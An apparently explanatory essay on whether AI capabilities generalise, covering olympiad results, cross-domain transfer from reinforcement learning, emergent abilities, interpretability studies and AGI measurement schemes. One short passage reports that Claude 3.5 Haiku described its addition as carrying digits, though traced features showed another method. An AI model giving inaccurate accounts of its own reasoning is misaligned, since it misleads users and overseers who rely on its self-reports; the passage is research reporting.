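The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary school students six new problems over two days and requires them to write full proofs. Each problem is worth seven points, for a total of 42.

In 2024 Google DeepMind tried that year's olympiad problems with two specialist systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a program check every step. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a symbolic reasoning program and solved only geometry problems. Together they solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, a mathematician and former olympiad gold medallist, marked the solutions. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students have four and a half hours for each set of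 three problems.

AlphaProof was a successor to AlphaZero that aimed for a valid proof instead of a checkmate, so its learning method had already transferred from board games to mathematics. But the transfer took a lot of work. DeepMind needed Lean, which other people had spent years developing, and a separate model to turn about a million ordinary problems into formal ones for practice. During the contest, AlphaProof also trained on variations of the problem it was trying to solve, much as test-time training does with ARC puzzles. It could apply what it learned only to problems that someone could state in Lean.

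A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a general language model had scored 35, enough for gold. The models read the problems and wrote their proofs in English, within the students' time limit. Both solved five problems and failed the last. The olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's solutions. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its solutions, so its score was not official.

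The companies had still prepared their models somewhat. Google said that it had trained its model on theorem-proving data, given it a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems, and added general hints about olympiad problems to its instructions. OpenAI said that it had used general-purpose reinforcement learning and no method made for the contest, but it didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to check. MathArena, an independent project that tests language models, tried publicly available models on the same problems, and the best scored only 13 points. The gold-medal models therefore had more computation, more training or both.

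Between 2024 and 2025, developers dropped the formal language, the human translators and the separate program for geometry, and the model that remained could also write an essay. By the transfer test, this change matters more than the extra seven points. The same general method was also enough for the ICPC, a university programming contest. Chollet and colleagues note that reasoning systems solved every problem at its 2025 world finals.

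The two are close, though. Both consist of short, self-contained problems with a definite standard of success, and both have a large body of past problems and solutions. Olympiad problems are new each year but can usually be solved with known techniques. Chollet and colleagues treat the olympiad as an example of their two conditions, good coverage and checkable answers. It fits the first well but the second less clearly, since no simple program can mark a proof written in English. If the models learned to write such proofs from training on problems with checkable answers, that would be a modest case of transfer.

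### Does training in mathematics help with anything else?

Controlled experiments can show whether training in one domain affects performance in others, at least for smaller models. Researchers train a language model in one domain, using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and measure how its performance changes in others. The olympiad results can't show this because the companies trained their models on many things at once.

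Some results are encouraging. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) made an influential case that gains in mathematics can transfer to other domains. According to *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), they found that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a wide range of general abilities, while training a model to imitate written solutions helped much less.

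*REASONING GYM* (2025) describes a test made of many kinds of automatically generated tasks. Researchers trained a small model with 3 billion weights on one category at a time, kept all examples from the test category out of training, and ran each test three times. Training on games improved algebra by 21.8% and a category called cognition by 13.1%, though the model remained poor at the games themselves. The researchers suggest that it had learned to handle constraints. Some of the gain may have come from rewarding the model during training for giving its answers in the right format, which would help in every category.

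Other experiments found little transfer between domains. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a model trained on logic problems reached about 97% on a logic test, but models trained on mathematics or science levelled off at roughly 30%. Later training could also undo earlier gains. A model trained on science and then on mathematics did worse at science than one trained on science alone, in one case by 12.9 points. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) found that training in mathematics helped with puzzles but often made programming worse.

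The choice of model may explain some of this disagreement. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave the same training on 48,000 mathematics problems to Alibaba's Qwen3, with 14 billion weights, and Google's Gemma 3, with 12 billion. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved where the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training helped with programming but not with everything else.

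### Why the same training can help or hurt

Cheng and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. Suppose that on a new kind of problem, it tries every possibility 60% of the time, uses algebra 30% of the time and draws a diagram 10% of the time. If training in mathematics rewards algebra and diagrams equally, and the new problem looks similar enough for this preference to carry over, the model will eventually stop trying every possibility. It will still use algebra three times as often as diagrams, so the shares become 75% and 25%. If only algebra works on the new problem, and the model always carries it out correctly, its success rate rises from 30% to 75%. If only trying every possibility works, its success rate falls from 60% to zero.

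On this account, training in mathematics changes which of a model's existing strategies it tends to use, rather than giving it a general ability to reason. Whether this helps depends on the next task. The mathematical argument is sound for the simplified model, but real networks aren't limited to a fixed list of strategies, and they can also get better at carrying out the ones they have.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) offers a different explanation, based on how training in each domain changes a model's weights. Training on one domain should help another if both push the weights in similar directions, and hurt it if they push in opposite directions. Mathematics and programming pushed the weights in the opposite direction from almost every other domain, and were most opposed to each other, while working with tables pushed in the same direction as science and logic. The researchers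 suspect that the models had already learned so much mathematics and programming in pretraining that further training only sharpened particular skills. If so, mathematics may be an unusually bad domain for testing transfer, and the poor results would be weaker evidence about other domains.

All these experiments used much smaller models than the leading ones and trained them for much less time, so the results may not hold at the largest scale. Still, the results make it risky to assume that success in one domain with checkable answers will spread to others. The same training method can be applied wherever someone can supply problems and rewards, but the skills a model learns in one domain only sometimes carry over to another.

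### Learning something new or using what was there

We need to know whether training taught a model a skill before we ask whether the skill transfers. Reinforcement learning may give a model new ways to solve problems, or it may only make the model use more often what it learned in pretraining. One way to investigate is to let the model try each problem many times, which reveals abilities that a single attempt would miss. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail on the first try, but it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 tries.

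Cheng and colleagues found that training usually raised a model's success rate on the first try but often lowered the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 tries, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task, both measures improved after Qwen was trained in mathematics. Its first-try success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share of problems it solved within 1,024 tries rose from 34% to 51%. By ordinary standards this is transfer from one domain to another, though about half the problems remained unsolved.

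Qwen also answered each of 240 questions 16 times before training and 16 times after. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 answers to that question. In one programming problem, the original model compared every pair of positions all 16 times, while the trained model used a much faster search method in 11 of its 16 answers.

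This doesn't prove that the strategies were new to the model. If it had originally used a strategy 5% of the time, there would still be a 44% chance of not seeing it in 16 answers. The faster search is also a standard technique that must have appeared many times in Qwen's training data. The model seems to have learned when to use it, which is a real improvement but not the kind of original idea that Benson-Tilsen is looking for.

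*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that models trained on ordinary chat requests, with a second neural network scoring the answers, improved at mathematics and programming nearly as much as models trained on mathematics itself. Transfer in the other direction was weaker. Improvement on open-ended requests required a network to score the answers, and rewards from an automatic checker soon stopped helping. These results suggest that much of the mathematical ability was probably present before this training. If so, most of the apparent transfer from these short training runs began in pretraining, when the models read about both subjects.

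## Whether emergent capabilities can stand in for explicit solutions

If language models pick up much of their mathematical ability in pretraining, that ability emerged without anyone designing it or training them specifically in it. With an explicit solution, a person works out how to do a task, writes down the method and can explain why it works. People who trust general methods expect emergent capabilities to make most explicit solutions unnecessary. Whether they are right depends partly on whether models have learned a general way of doing a task or a collection of shortcuts that happen to work on the questions people ask.

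### Yudkowsky on emergence

In *The Futility of Emergence*, a 2007 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to people who call intelligence "an emergent phenomenon" as though that explained it. He accepted saying that one thing "emerges from" another when a detailed, testable model describes how, as when chemistry emerges from interactions between atoms. But he argued that "emergence" applies to everything larger than a quark, so learning that intelligence is emergent doesn't help anyone make new predictions. He suggested deleting the word from a sentence to see whether the sentence loses any meaning.

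In the sentence "Language models have an emergent ability to translate", "emergent" means that nobody built the ability or trained for it specifically. The word doesn't explain how the models translate or which sentences they will get wrong.

A year later, in a post from his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky criticised plans to build AI without understanding intelligence. These included running the best available neural network on a computer as powerful as the brain, waiting for the internet to become complex enough, entering common-sense facts until intelligence appeared, copying the brain piece by piece, and repeating evolution on a computer. He compared the people behind such plans to alchemists, who memorised what acids do without knowing about atoms. He accepted that copying the brain or repeating evolution would eventually work, though repeating evolution might need a computer the size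 of the Moon. But he objected that people without insight tend to promise too much, and that whoever built a mind this way couldn't predict what it would do.

The obvious reply is that evolution produced human brains without understanding anything, and that machine learning routinely produces working programs that nobody understands. Hanson added that some systems may just be a mass of details, and asked how often the insights Yudkowsky hoped for occur. Yudkowsky answered that whether such insights exist is a separate question from whether anyone will find them soon.

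Neural networks have since done much better than Yudkowsky expected. In 2008 he wrote that they had been failing to produce real AI for 30 years. In a 2023 TED talk he called modern AI systems "giant, inscrutable matrices" that developers nudge until they work, and guessed that something smarter than humanity was zero to two breakthroughs away, each about as big as the transformer. So he now thinks people could soon build such a mind without understanding it, though he still thinks doing so would be dangerous. He and Nate Soares also argue, in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page in the online supplement to their book, that people could understand intelligence in principle. They point out that it has structure and regularities, and that scientists have usually managed to explain things that once seemed inexplicable.

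### Whether abilities appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) used "emergent" more narrowly, for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones don't. It concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they had about 13 billion weights, then improved steeply. Scaling therefore looked promising but hard to plan, since the next model might gain unforeseen abilities.

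Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that most of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. As in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors add up over many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p¹⁰. That is 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% at 0.8, 35% at 0.9 and 60% at 0.95. So a model can improve steadily at the steps while its score on a test that only counts complete answers stays near zero and then rises rapidly. Yudkowsky made a similar point in a 2011 debate with Hanson, saying that someone who dials 90% of his phone number correctly still doesn't reach him.

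When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic, GPT-3's scores rose smoothly with model size. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps in a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. They could also create jumps in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

But partial credit can hide large errors. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a model that adds 4,237 and 5,487 and answers 2,724 instead of 9,724. Only one digit is wrong, so the answer earns most of the credit, but it is off by 7,000. Partial credit is more useful for forecasting what the next model will do, but someone who needs the sum would rather have a test that counts this answer as a failure.

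Smooth scores can also improve when ability doesn't. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) discusses the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between a model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. On a test with four choices per question, each right equally often, a model that is always certain of the first choice scores 1.5 on average, and a model that gives every choice 25% scores 0.75. The second score is better, but neither model can tell which answer is right. The paper compares models by their pretraining loss instead of their size and finds that, on some tasks, performance stays at the level of guessing until the loss falls below a certain point, even with smooth scores.

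Reviews still treat the dispute as open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts the sharp jumps in all-or-nothing scores with the smooth curves of the underlying probabilities. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that choosing a score also means deciding what counts as mastering a task. It also reports the view that many of these abilities are by-products of in-context learning, which means picking up a task from the text of the prompt. In that case, one general ability would explain many that look separate. The later work has settled fairly little. Scoring rules can create jumps, so a jump on a graph is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model, but a smoother score doesn't remove every threshold.

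### A test that was meant to require common sense

The history of the Winograd Schema Challenge shows how hard it is to tell from a model's answers what it has learned. Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern proposed the challenge in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test. It consists of questions about pronouns, such as what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The answer is the trophy, but changing "big" to "small" makes it the suitcase.

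In the Winograd Schema Challenge, a program must work out what "it" refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Grammar doesn't help, because "it" could refer to either noun. The designers also wanted questions that nobody could answer by counting which words tend to appear together. They reasoned that a program would then need people's knowledge of the world, in this case that a large object won't fit into a smaller container. In a 2016 contest, the best program got 58% right, not much better than guessing.

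Language models did much better within three years. To answer a question, researchers replaced the pronoun with each noun in turn and chose the sentence to which the model gave the higher probability. GPT-2 got about 71% of the standard 273 questions right in 2019. In the same year, a model called RoBERTa reached 90%, close to the human level, without being given any rules about containers. It had first been trained on WinoGrande, a collection of about 44,000 similar questions written by paid workers.

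The questions were easier than their designers had intended. Levesque and his colleagues had warned against questions that could be answered by word association. For example, if a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going fast, "racecar" and "fast" already go together. Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that about 13.5% of the standard questions had a weakness of this kind. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested models without training them specifically for the task, and gave credit only when a model answered both versions of a question correctly. Under these conditions, the popular language models of the time did about as well as guessing.

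In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Davis, Morgenstern, Gary Marcus and two other researchers accepted that language models had beaten the test but denied that the models had acquired common sense. A machine that has read billions of sentences may have another way to do a task that people can only do by using common sense. Benson-Tilsen's argument about language models has the same form. Both arguments have the weakness that no success by a model could refute them.

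Today's much larger models do better on such questions, but the original questions have been online for years, so high scores may partly reflect memorized answers. Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by examining the computations inside a network as it produces an answer.

### Symbols that nobody built in

In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers that every layer updates. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, and a large model has thousands of them. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) investigated how these heads work together in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta.

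Researchers tested Llama on small pattern puzzles. They might give it "lamp river lamp" and "cloud fork cloud" as examples, then have it complete "stone violin". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "stone". If the examples had been "lamp river river" and "cloud fork fork", the pattern would be ABB and the answer "violin". The words were random, so associations between them didn't help. Llama completed 95% of the puzzles correctly. Marcus had used the same two patterns in 1999, with nonsense syllables, to argue that seven-month-old babies can learn abstract rules.

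To find the heads responsible, Yang and colleagues ran the model on two versions of a puzzle and copied a head's output from one run into the other. For example, "lamp river lamp" and "river lamp lamp" both end in "lamp", which repeats the first word in one case and the second word in the other. If a head only records the word itself, copying its output should change nothing. If it records the word's role in the pattern, the model should switch to the other pattern's answer.

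Fairly few heads passed this test, and they worked in three stages. Heads in the early layers turned each word into its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predicted which role came next, and heads in later layers found the word that filled this role in the unfinished example. When Yang and colleagues turned off the most important heads of any one of these kinds, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Starting with the least important heads in the same layers, they had to turn off almost all of them to get the same result.

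This is close to what Marcus means by a rule with variables, and it came from ordinary training. But the roles weren't perfectly abstract, since the heads' outputs kept some trace of the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest this could explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others, as people do with Wason's cards. They studied only one model and one very simple puzzle.

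### Replacing a network's representations with an equation

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, covered many more networks and tasks. The researchers, who included Smolensky, investigated whether networks learn to use his tensor products, which combine a word with its role, without being explicitly designed to.

Their method, DISCOVER, starts with a guess about how a network divides its input into parts and roles. For a list of letters, the parts might be the letters and the roles their positions. The researchers then fit an equation that can only combine parts and roles in Smolensky's way, so that its output is as close as possible to the numbers inside the network. Finally, they replace the network's numbers with the equation's and let the network finish the task. If the network still gives the right answer, the equation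 has captured the information the network needed.

They first tried this on small networks that reversed lists of up to six letters. The equation worked almost perfectly when each letter's role was its position counted from both ends. Even in the worst of ten networks, 99.98% of the answers were right. An equation that recorded the letters but ignored their order did badly. It worked well, however, for networks that learned to sort letters alphabetically, a task where the original order is irrelevant. The networks therefore seem to keep this positional structure only when the task requires it.

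The largest experiment tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open language model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, logical deduction, predicting the output of short programs and three ways of rewriting a sentence. In every layer, McCoy and colleagues replaced the numbers the model had computed for the whole problem, leaving only those for the fixed wording of the instructions. The largest drop in average accuracy was 2.36%, in arithmetic.

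The researchers could also change one part of a problem inside the model. Given −2 + 3 × −4, GPT-OSS should answer −14. They subtracted the numbers that represented 3 in its position and added those that represented 8 there, which should have changed the answer to −34. Changes of this type worked 97.8% of the time. In a sentence about economists and polite tourists, they could make the model behave as if the economists had been polite. The average success rate across 31 types of change was 90.3%.

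Another test bears on Fodor and Pylyshyn's old worry that a network might store "dogs as chaser" and "dogs as chased" as two unrelated facts. McCoy and colleagues left certain combinations, such as the letter C in third place, out of the data they used to fit the equation. For most of the small networks, the equation still predicted well how the network would represent the missing combinations. This was possible only if the networks combined letters and positions in a consistent way.

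However, the results depend on people choosing the roles. In GPT-OSS, the best roles were specific to the task, such as "second letter in the list called x", and general positions worked less well. The equation also describes how a network stores a problem, not how it works out the answer. GPT-OSS stored the logical problems in an orderly way but got only 76% of them right.

### When a network learns the rule

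In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) investigated why networks don't always learn symbols. They trained small transformers from scratch on the ABA and ABB puzzle. Then they swapped the representations of A and B inside each network and measured how often it switched to the other pattern's answer, which they called the flip rate. A high flip rate suggests that the network uses abstract roles.

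| What they varied | Flip rate with less variety | Flip rate with more variety |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | near 0% (200) | 100% (100,000) |
| Size of vocabulary | 0% (50 words) | close to 100% (500 words) |
| Number of rules, with 100 words | 5% (2 rules) | 95% (10 rules) |
| Share of words tied to one role | near 0% (all) | 98% (none) |

In the last row, every word appeared only as A or only as B in training, so a network could memorise each word's role and ignore the pattern. These networks still scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions, but when Li and Webb reversed the roles, those with a small vocabulary failed. Networks with a larger vocabulary passed this test too, so a network may sometimes learn something general even when the flip rate is low.

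The architecture mattered much less. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols, and the flip rate stayed at about 90% or higher. Even a plain network without attention showed the same signs of using abstract roles. This is good evidence that designers don't have to build symbols in, but they may still have to supply varied data, and many real subjects have a few very common cases and many rare ones.

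Networks with a vocabulary of 50 or 100 words reached 95% accuracy without using roles, and their flip rate rose sharply only after much more training. A graph of accuracy would have missed almost all of this change, because the score hardly moved while the network changed a lot. In the dispute over sudden abilities, critics had worried about the opposite case, in which the score jumps without a jump in the network.

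### Arithmetic from many small shortcuts

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Yaniv Nikankin, Anja Reusch and colleagues found a less orderly process in four language models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, that answered short arithmetic questions without writing any steps. They traced each answer back to the units that affected it, turned units off to see which ones mattered, and checked which numbers activated the important ones.

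About 1.5% of the units in each relevant layer did most of the arithmetic, and each followed a simple rule of thumb. One might become active when the answer lies in a certain range, and another when one of the numbers has a particular last digit. The researchers didn't find the method children learn at school of working through the columns and carrying.

Together, such rules can produce an exact answer. For 226 − 68, one unit might favour answers from 150 to 180, another answers that end in 8, and a third answers from 100 to 160. Only 158 fits all three, so the model would output it. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". When they turned off units whose rules applied to a particular question, the model did much worse on it than when they turned off the same number of other important units.

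Other researchers have found that language models use more than tricks for the same skill. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that models of similar size place numbers along a spiral and add them by a kind of rotation, like moving the hand of a clock. A rule of thumb about last digits could be one visible part of such a method. The shortcuts also don't contradict McCoy's results, because a model could store a problem in an orderly way and then use shortcuts to solve it.

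The study also covered only numbers short enough to form a single token and models that had to answer at once. A person who multiplies 7 by 8 from memory doesn't follow a procedure either. A reasoning model can write the columns out or run a program, so the shortcuts limit its immediate answers more than its overall ability.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler could predict the paths of the planets decades before Isaac Newton explained them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa, Peter Chang and colleagues asked whether a neural network that learned to predict such paths would also learn the laws that explain them. They trained a transformer with about 109 million weights on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. It learned to predict positions very accurately, even in systems that weren't in its training data.

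Newton's law says that the gravitational force between two bodies is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling the distance reduces the force to a quarter. All the paths in the training data followed this law. If the network had learned it, a little further training should have been enough to teach it to predict forces.

Vafa and colleagues gave the network that training, then used a program that searches for the simplest formula to fit a set of predictions. The formula it found for the network's forces contained sines of the distance and was nothing like Newton's. The program also found different formulas for different groups of solar systems. The network seemed to have learned several separate ways of predicting paths rather than a single law. Some leading reasoning models of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3, also failed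 to find Newton's law when the researchers gave them examples of forces, although the law must have appeared many times in their training data.

The network may not have needed to learn about forces. Its original training rewarded only predicting a planet's next position, which can largely be done from its recent positions. The experiment shows what the network relied on when given a new task with few examples, and a better way of extracting the law might have found more. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a network that predicts something well has learned why it happens.

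### What an explicit solution offers

To replace an explicit solution completely, an emergent capability would have to match its reliability, known limits and explanatory power as well as its correct predictions. Anyone who applies Newton's law of gravitation properly, for example, gets the same answer every time. Physicists know the law's range of validity and can say how wrong it will be outside that range. The law also explains falling apples, tides and orbits by the same force.

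Emergent capabilities have done best on reliability. Language models now perform many tasks well enough that people pay to use them, and taking a majority vote over repeated attempts can make them more reliable. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority is right about 97% of the time with three attempts and about 99% with five. Voting helped a small language model make more than a million correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi.

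But voting only removes accidental errors. Marcus's network, which had learned to end every number in 0, would give the same wrong answer to an odd number every time. An explicit method can also be more reliable than a network that has learned something like it. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct sentences from the numbers a language model had stored at the full stop. With complex sentences, it often did much better with the equation's numbers than with the model's own. The researchers think the language models used the right structure but stored it imprecisely.

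Knowing where an emergent capability is reliable is a much bigger problem. Newton's law is slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit, and Einstein's theory puts the error at 43 seconds of arc per century, about a hundredth of a degree. Nobody can calculate the error in a language model's legal advice this way. Good results on ordinary questions don't help much, because networks that had memorised each word's role and networks that had learned the pattern both passed Li and Webb's ordinary test.

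Vafa and colleagues found a practical example in 2024. They trained a transformer on taxi journeys in New York until nearly all the turns it proposed were legal. When they closed 1% of the streets, forcing it to find detours, its success rate fell from almost 100% to 67%. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained streets that don't exist. A driver with an accurate map would have lost only a few minutes to the closures. Users could not have discovered this weakness from the network's nearly perfect record on normal days.

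People can sometimes use something without knowing the range over which it works. Doctors relied on trials and experience to prescribe aspirin for more than 70 years before anyone worked out how it acts. The same approach can work for an AI system if it is used on cases similar to those people have tested. It works less well for general intelligence, which by definition includes handling new domains.

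A model's account of how it solved a problem can be misleading. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done this, it described adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text, separately from learning to add.

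So far, explanations of emergent capabilities have mostly come from researchers who analyse the network after the capabilities have emerged. This work is slow and incomplete. McCoy and colleagues needed more than 3,000 hours of computing on powerful chips to analyse a single network on six tasks, and they explained only how it stored the problems. Still, they produced the kind of specific model Yudkowsky had asked for in 2007, one that predicts what a network will do when someone changes part of it.

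A neural network can also write an explicit solution that people can use without trusting the network. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose programs and automatic tests select the best, found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous general method, from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can check with algebra that the new method works for every such pair of matrices. Nobody had to know how the language models came up with it, but people did have to supply a test for whether a method was correct.

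## Whether the core problems must be solved together

AlphaEvolve could look for a better way to multiply matrices because people had already chosen the goal and written a test for success. In an unfamiliar situation, a generally intelligent system would have to find the goal itself, learn how its surroundings behave and make a plan. Some researchers doubt that anyone can solve these problems one at a time, because solving each one seems to require solving the others.

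### How the problems depend on one another

Suppose someone finds a strange machine with eight unlabelled buttons. To plan which buttons to press, they need a world model, in this case some idea of what each button does. They can only get it by exploring, which means pressing buttons and watching what happens. But there are over a billion possible sequences of ten presses, so they need a goal to decide which are worth trying. Nobody has told them what the machine is for, so they have to guess a goal, such as getting coffee, from what they have seen so far. Planning therefore needs a model, modelling needs exploration, exploration needs a goal, and finding a goal needs a model.

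The example shows that a system needs all these abilities when it acts, but not that researchers have to develop them all at once. The circle can also start from crude versions of each ability. A few random presses give the system a poor model, which it can use to choose slightly better presses. AlphaZero started with random weights and improved in much this way.

DeepMind's game programs are good evidence that researchers can solve the core problems one at a time. People gave AlphaZero the rules of each game as its world model, and MuZero later learned its own model while keeping much the same search. However, MuZero's model learned only what the search needed, so modelling and planning did develop together in training, and people still supplied the goal.

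### A complete but crude mind

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) gives an early argument for building the parts together. It describes human intelligence as a system of many specialised, interdependent parts. Most of them do jobs inside the mind, much as the heart supplies the body with oxygen instead of helping with one activity such as hunting. Without a heart, the whole body stops working. In Minsky's society of agents, by contrast, another agent can take over when one gets stuck.

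Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's failures on "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle would explain intelligence. He accepted that people could train neural networks on many kinds of problem, but wrote that "genericity is not the same as generality". In his view, a learning method that works on any single problem is only a tool, and a mind needs the right parts working together.

He also thought the difficulties multiply. His example was how a mind stores a concept such as "triangular". The stored concept must let the mind recognise triangular things and imagine new ones. It must combine with other concepts, so that a person can picture a triangular light bulb. And it must be learnable from experience without an impossible amount of computation. If one design in a hundred met each requirement, and the requirements were independent, only one in a million would meet all three.

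But the requirements may not be independent. McCoy and colleagues analysed networks that had learned from examples to store words combined with their roles, though nobody had designed them to. A method that produces one required property may also produce others, in which case the difficulties don't simply multiply.

Yudkowsky's account of evolution also weakens the case for solving all the core problems at once. He imagined an eye that needs five genes, each carried by a fifth of the population. If people inherited the genes independently, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Evolution therefore has to add new parts one at a time to parts that are already common because they are useful for something else. On this account, the parts of human intelligence accumulated over a long time, and were useful before anything was generally intelligent.

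Yudkowsky expected human designers to do better than evolution, because they can plan several parts at once. He thought they would start with a "complete but imbecilic mind" and improve it. So far, companies have followed a route closer to evolution's. They sell systems that are very good at some things and very bad at others, then work on the weaknesses.

### Twenty-three separate requirements

*What General Intelligence Requires* (Bakshi, 2026) also concludes that no single advance will be enough. Yudkowsky reached that conclusion because he thought the parts of a mind depend on one another, but Bakshi argues that the requirements for general intelligence are so separate that progress on one won't carry over to the rest.

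Bakshi lists 23 requirements, drawn from AI research, anthropology, law and economics. They include reasoning about causes, connecting words to things in the world, learning from earlier generations and understanding other people's incentives. To stay on the list, a requirement had to be necessary for any general intelligence, different from the others and supported by at least two independent fields.

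The argument that the core problems are separate comes from a 1974 paper by Jerry Fodor. Fodor held that the concepts of economics or psychology can't be translated into physics, because the same thing can take many physical forms. Money can be coins, shells or numbers in a bank's computer, so no law about metal could replace a law about money. Bakshi extends this to the 23 requirements. For example, a complete account of how a system connects words to things wouldn't explain how it reasons about incentives.

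Even if that is right, a single advance might still produce general intelligence, because abilities that differ in kind can have a common cause. A good school improves children's arithmetic and their knowledge of history, though neither subject can be reduced to the other. Similarly, one training method might improve many of the abilities on Bakshi's list.

Bakshi says that advances in language models have not improved the control of robots. This is doubtful, because π0, the robot network from the Tower of Hanoi experiment, was built on a model of images and text. One of Bakshi's testable predictions is that no single change in architecture will bring proportional gains in both physical tasks and ordinary reasoning within one generation of models. This is a fair test of whether progress carries over between the two, though a failure to improve at physical tasks might only show that the training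 data contained few of them.

If the requirements are separate, researchers could work through them one by one, so Bakshi's argument is a reason to check every requirement but not to solve them together.

### An uneven profile

One way to check is to measure each ability separately. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song, Marcus and colleagues (2025) count an AI system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. They took ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed from more than a century of test results, and made each worth ten points.

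| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's weakest ability was storing long-term memories. The tests for this include recalling a conversation from the day before, repeating an address the user mentioned earlier and applying a new document formatting rule throughout the week. Between the two models, the reasoning score rose from 0 to 7 while the memory storage score stayed at 0, so one ability can evidently improve a great deal without the others improving too.

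Hendrycks and colleagues also cite two 2024 studies which found that many AI capabilities improve together as pretraining computation increases. This finding counts against Bakshi's view that no single kind of progress can improve abilities across the list. It doesn't show that the abilities help one another, because the extra computation might improve each separately.

But Hendrycks and colleagues think the total alone is an incomplete measure of intelligence. They compare intelligence to an engine, whose weakest part limits its power, and say that a system with a score of 90% and no long-term memory would suffer from "amnesia". They also warn about "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, developers make up for a model's lack of memory by putting whole programs into the text it is currently reading. This takes much more computation as the text grows,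 and it stops working when a task depends on weeks of earlier experience.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, turns the point about weak parts into a formula. Instead of the ordinary average of n scores s₁, s₂, … sₙ, Fourati uses

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p gets smaller, low scores count for more. The case p = 0 is defined separately, as the n-th root of the product of the n scores. A system that scores 90 on one ability and 10 on another gets 50 with p = 1, 30 with p = 0 and 18 with p = −1, while a system that scores 50 on both always gets 50. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 falls to 24% and GPT-4 to 7% by this measure.

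Those percentages are less exact than they look. If any score is zero, Mₚ is zero for every p ≤ 0. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with a tiny number, and a different tiny number would change GPT-5's result.

The formula is more useful for showing what progress would look like if the abilities do limit one another. Suppose GPT-5's score for storing memories rose from 0 to 3 out of 10 and nothing else changed. The ordinary average would rise from 57% to 60%, but the p = 0 score would rise from zero to about 54%. Researchers could therefore improve a system part by part for years with almost no effect on tasks that need every part, then see a large improvement when they fixed the last weak part.

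### Games that need several abilities at once

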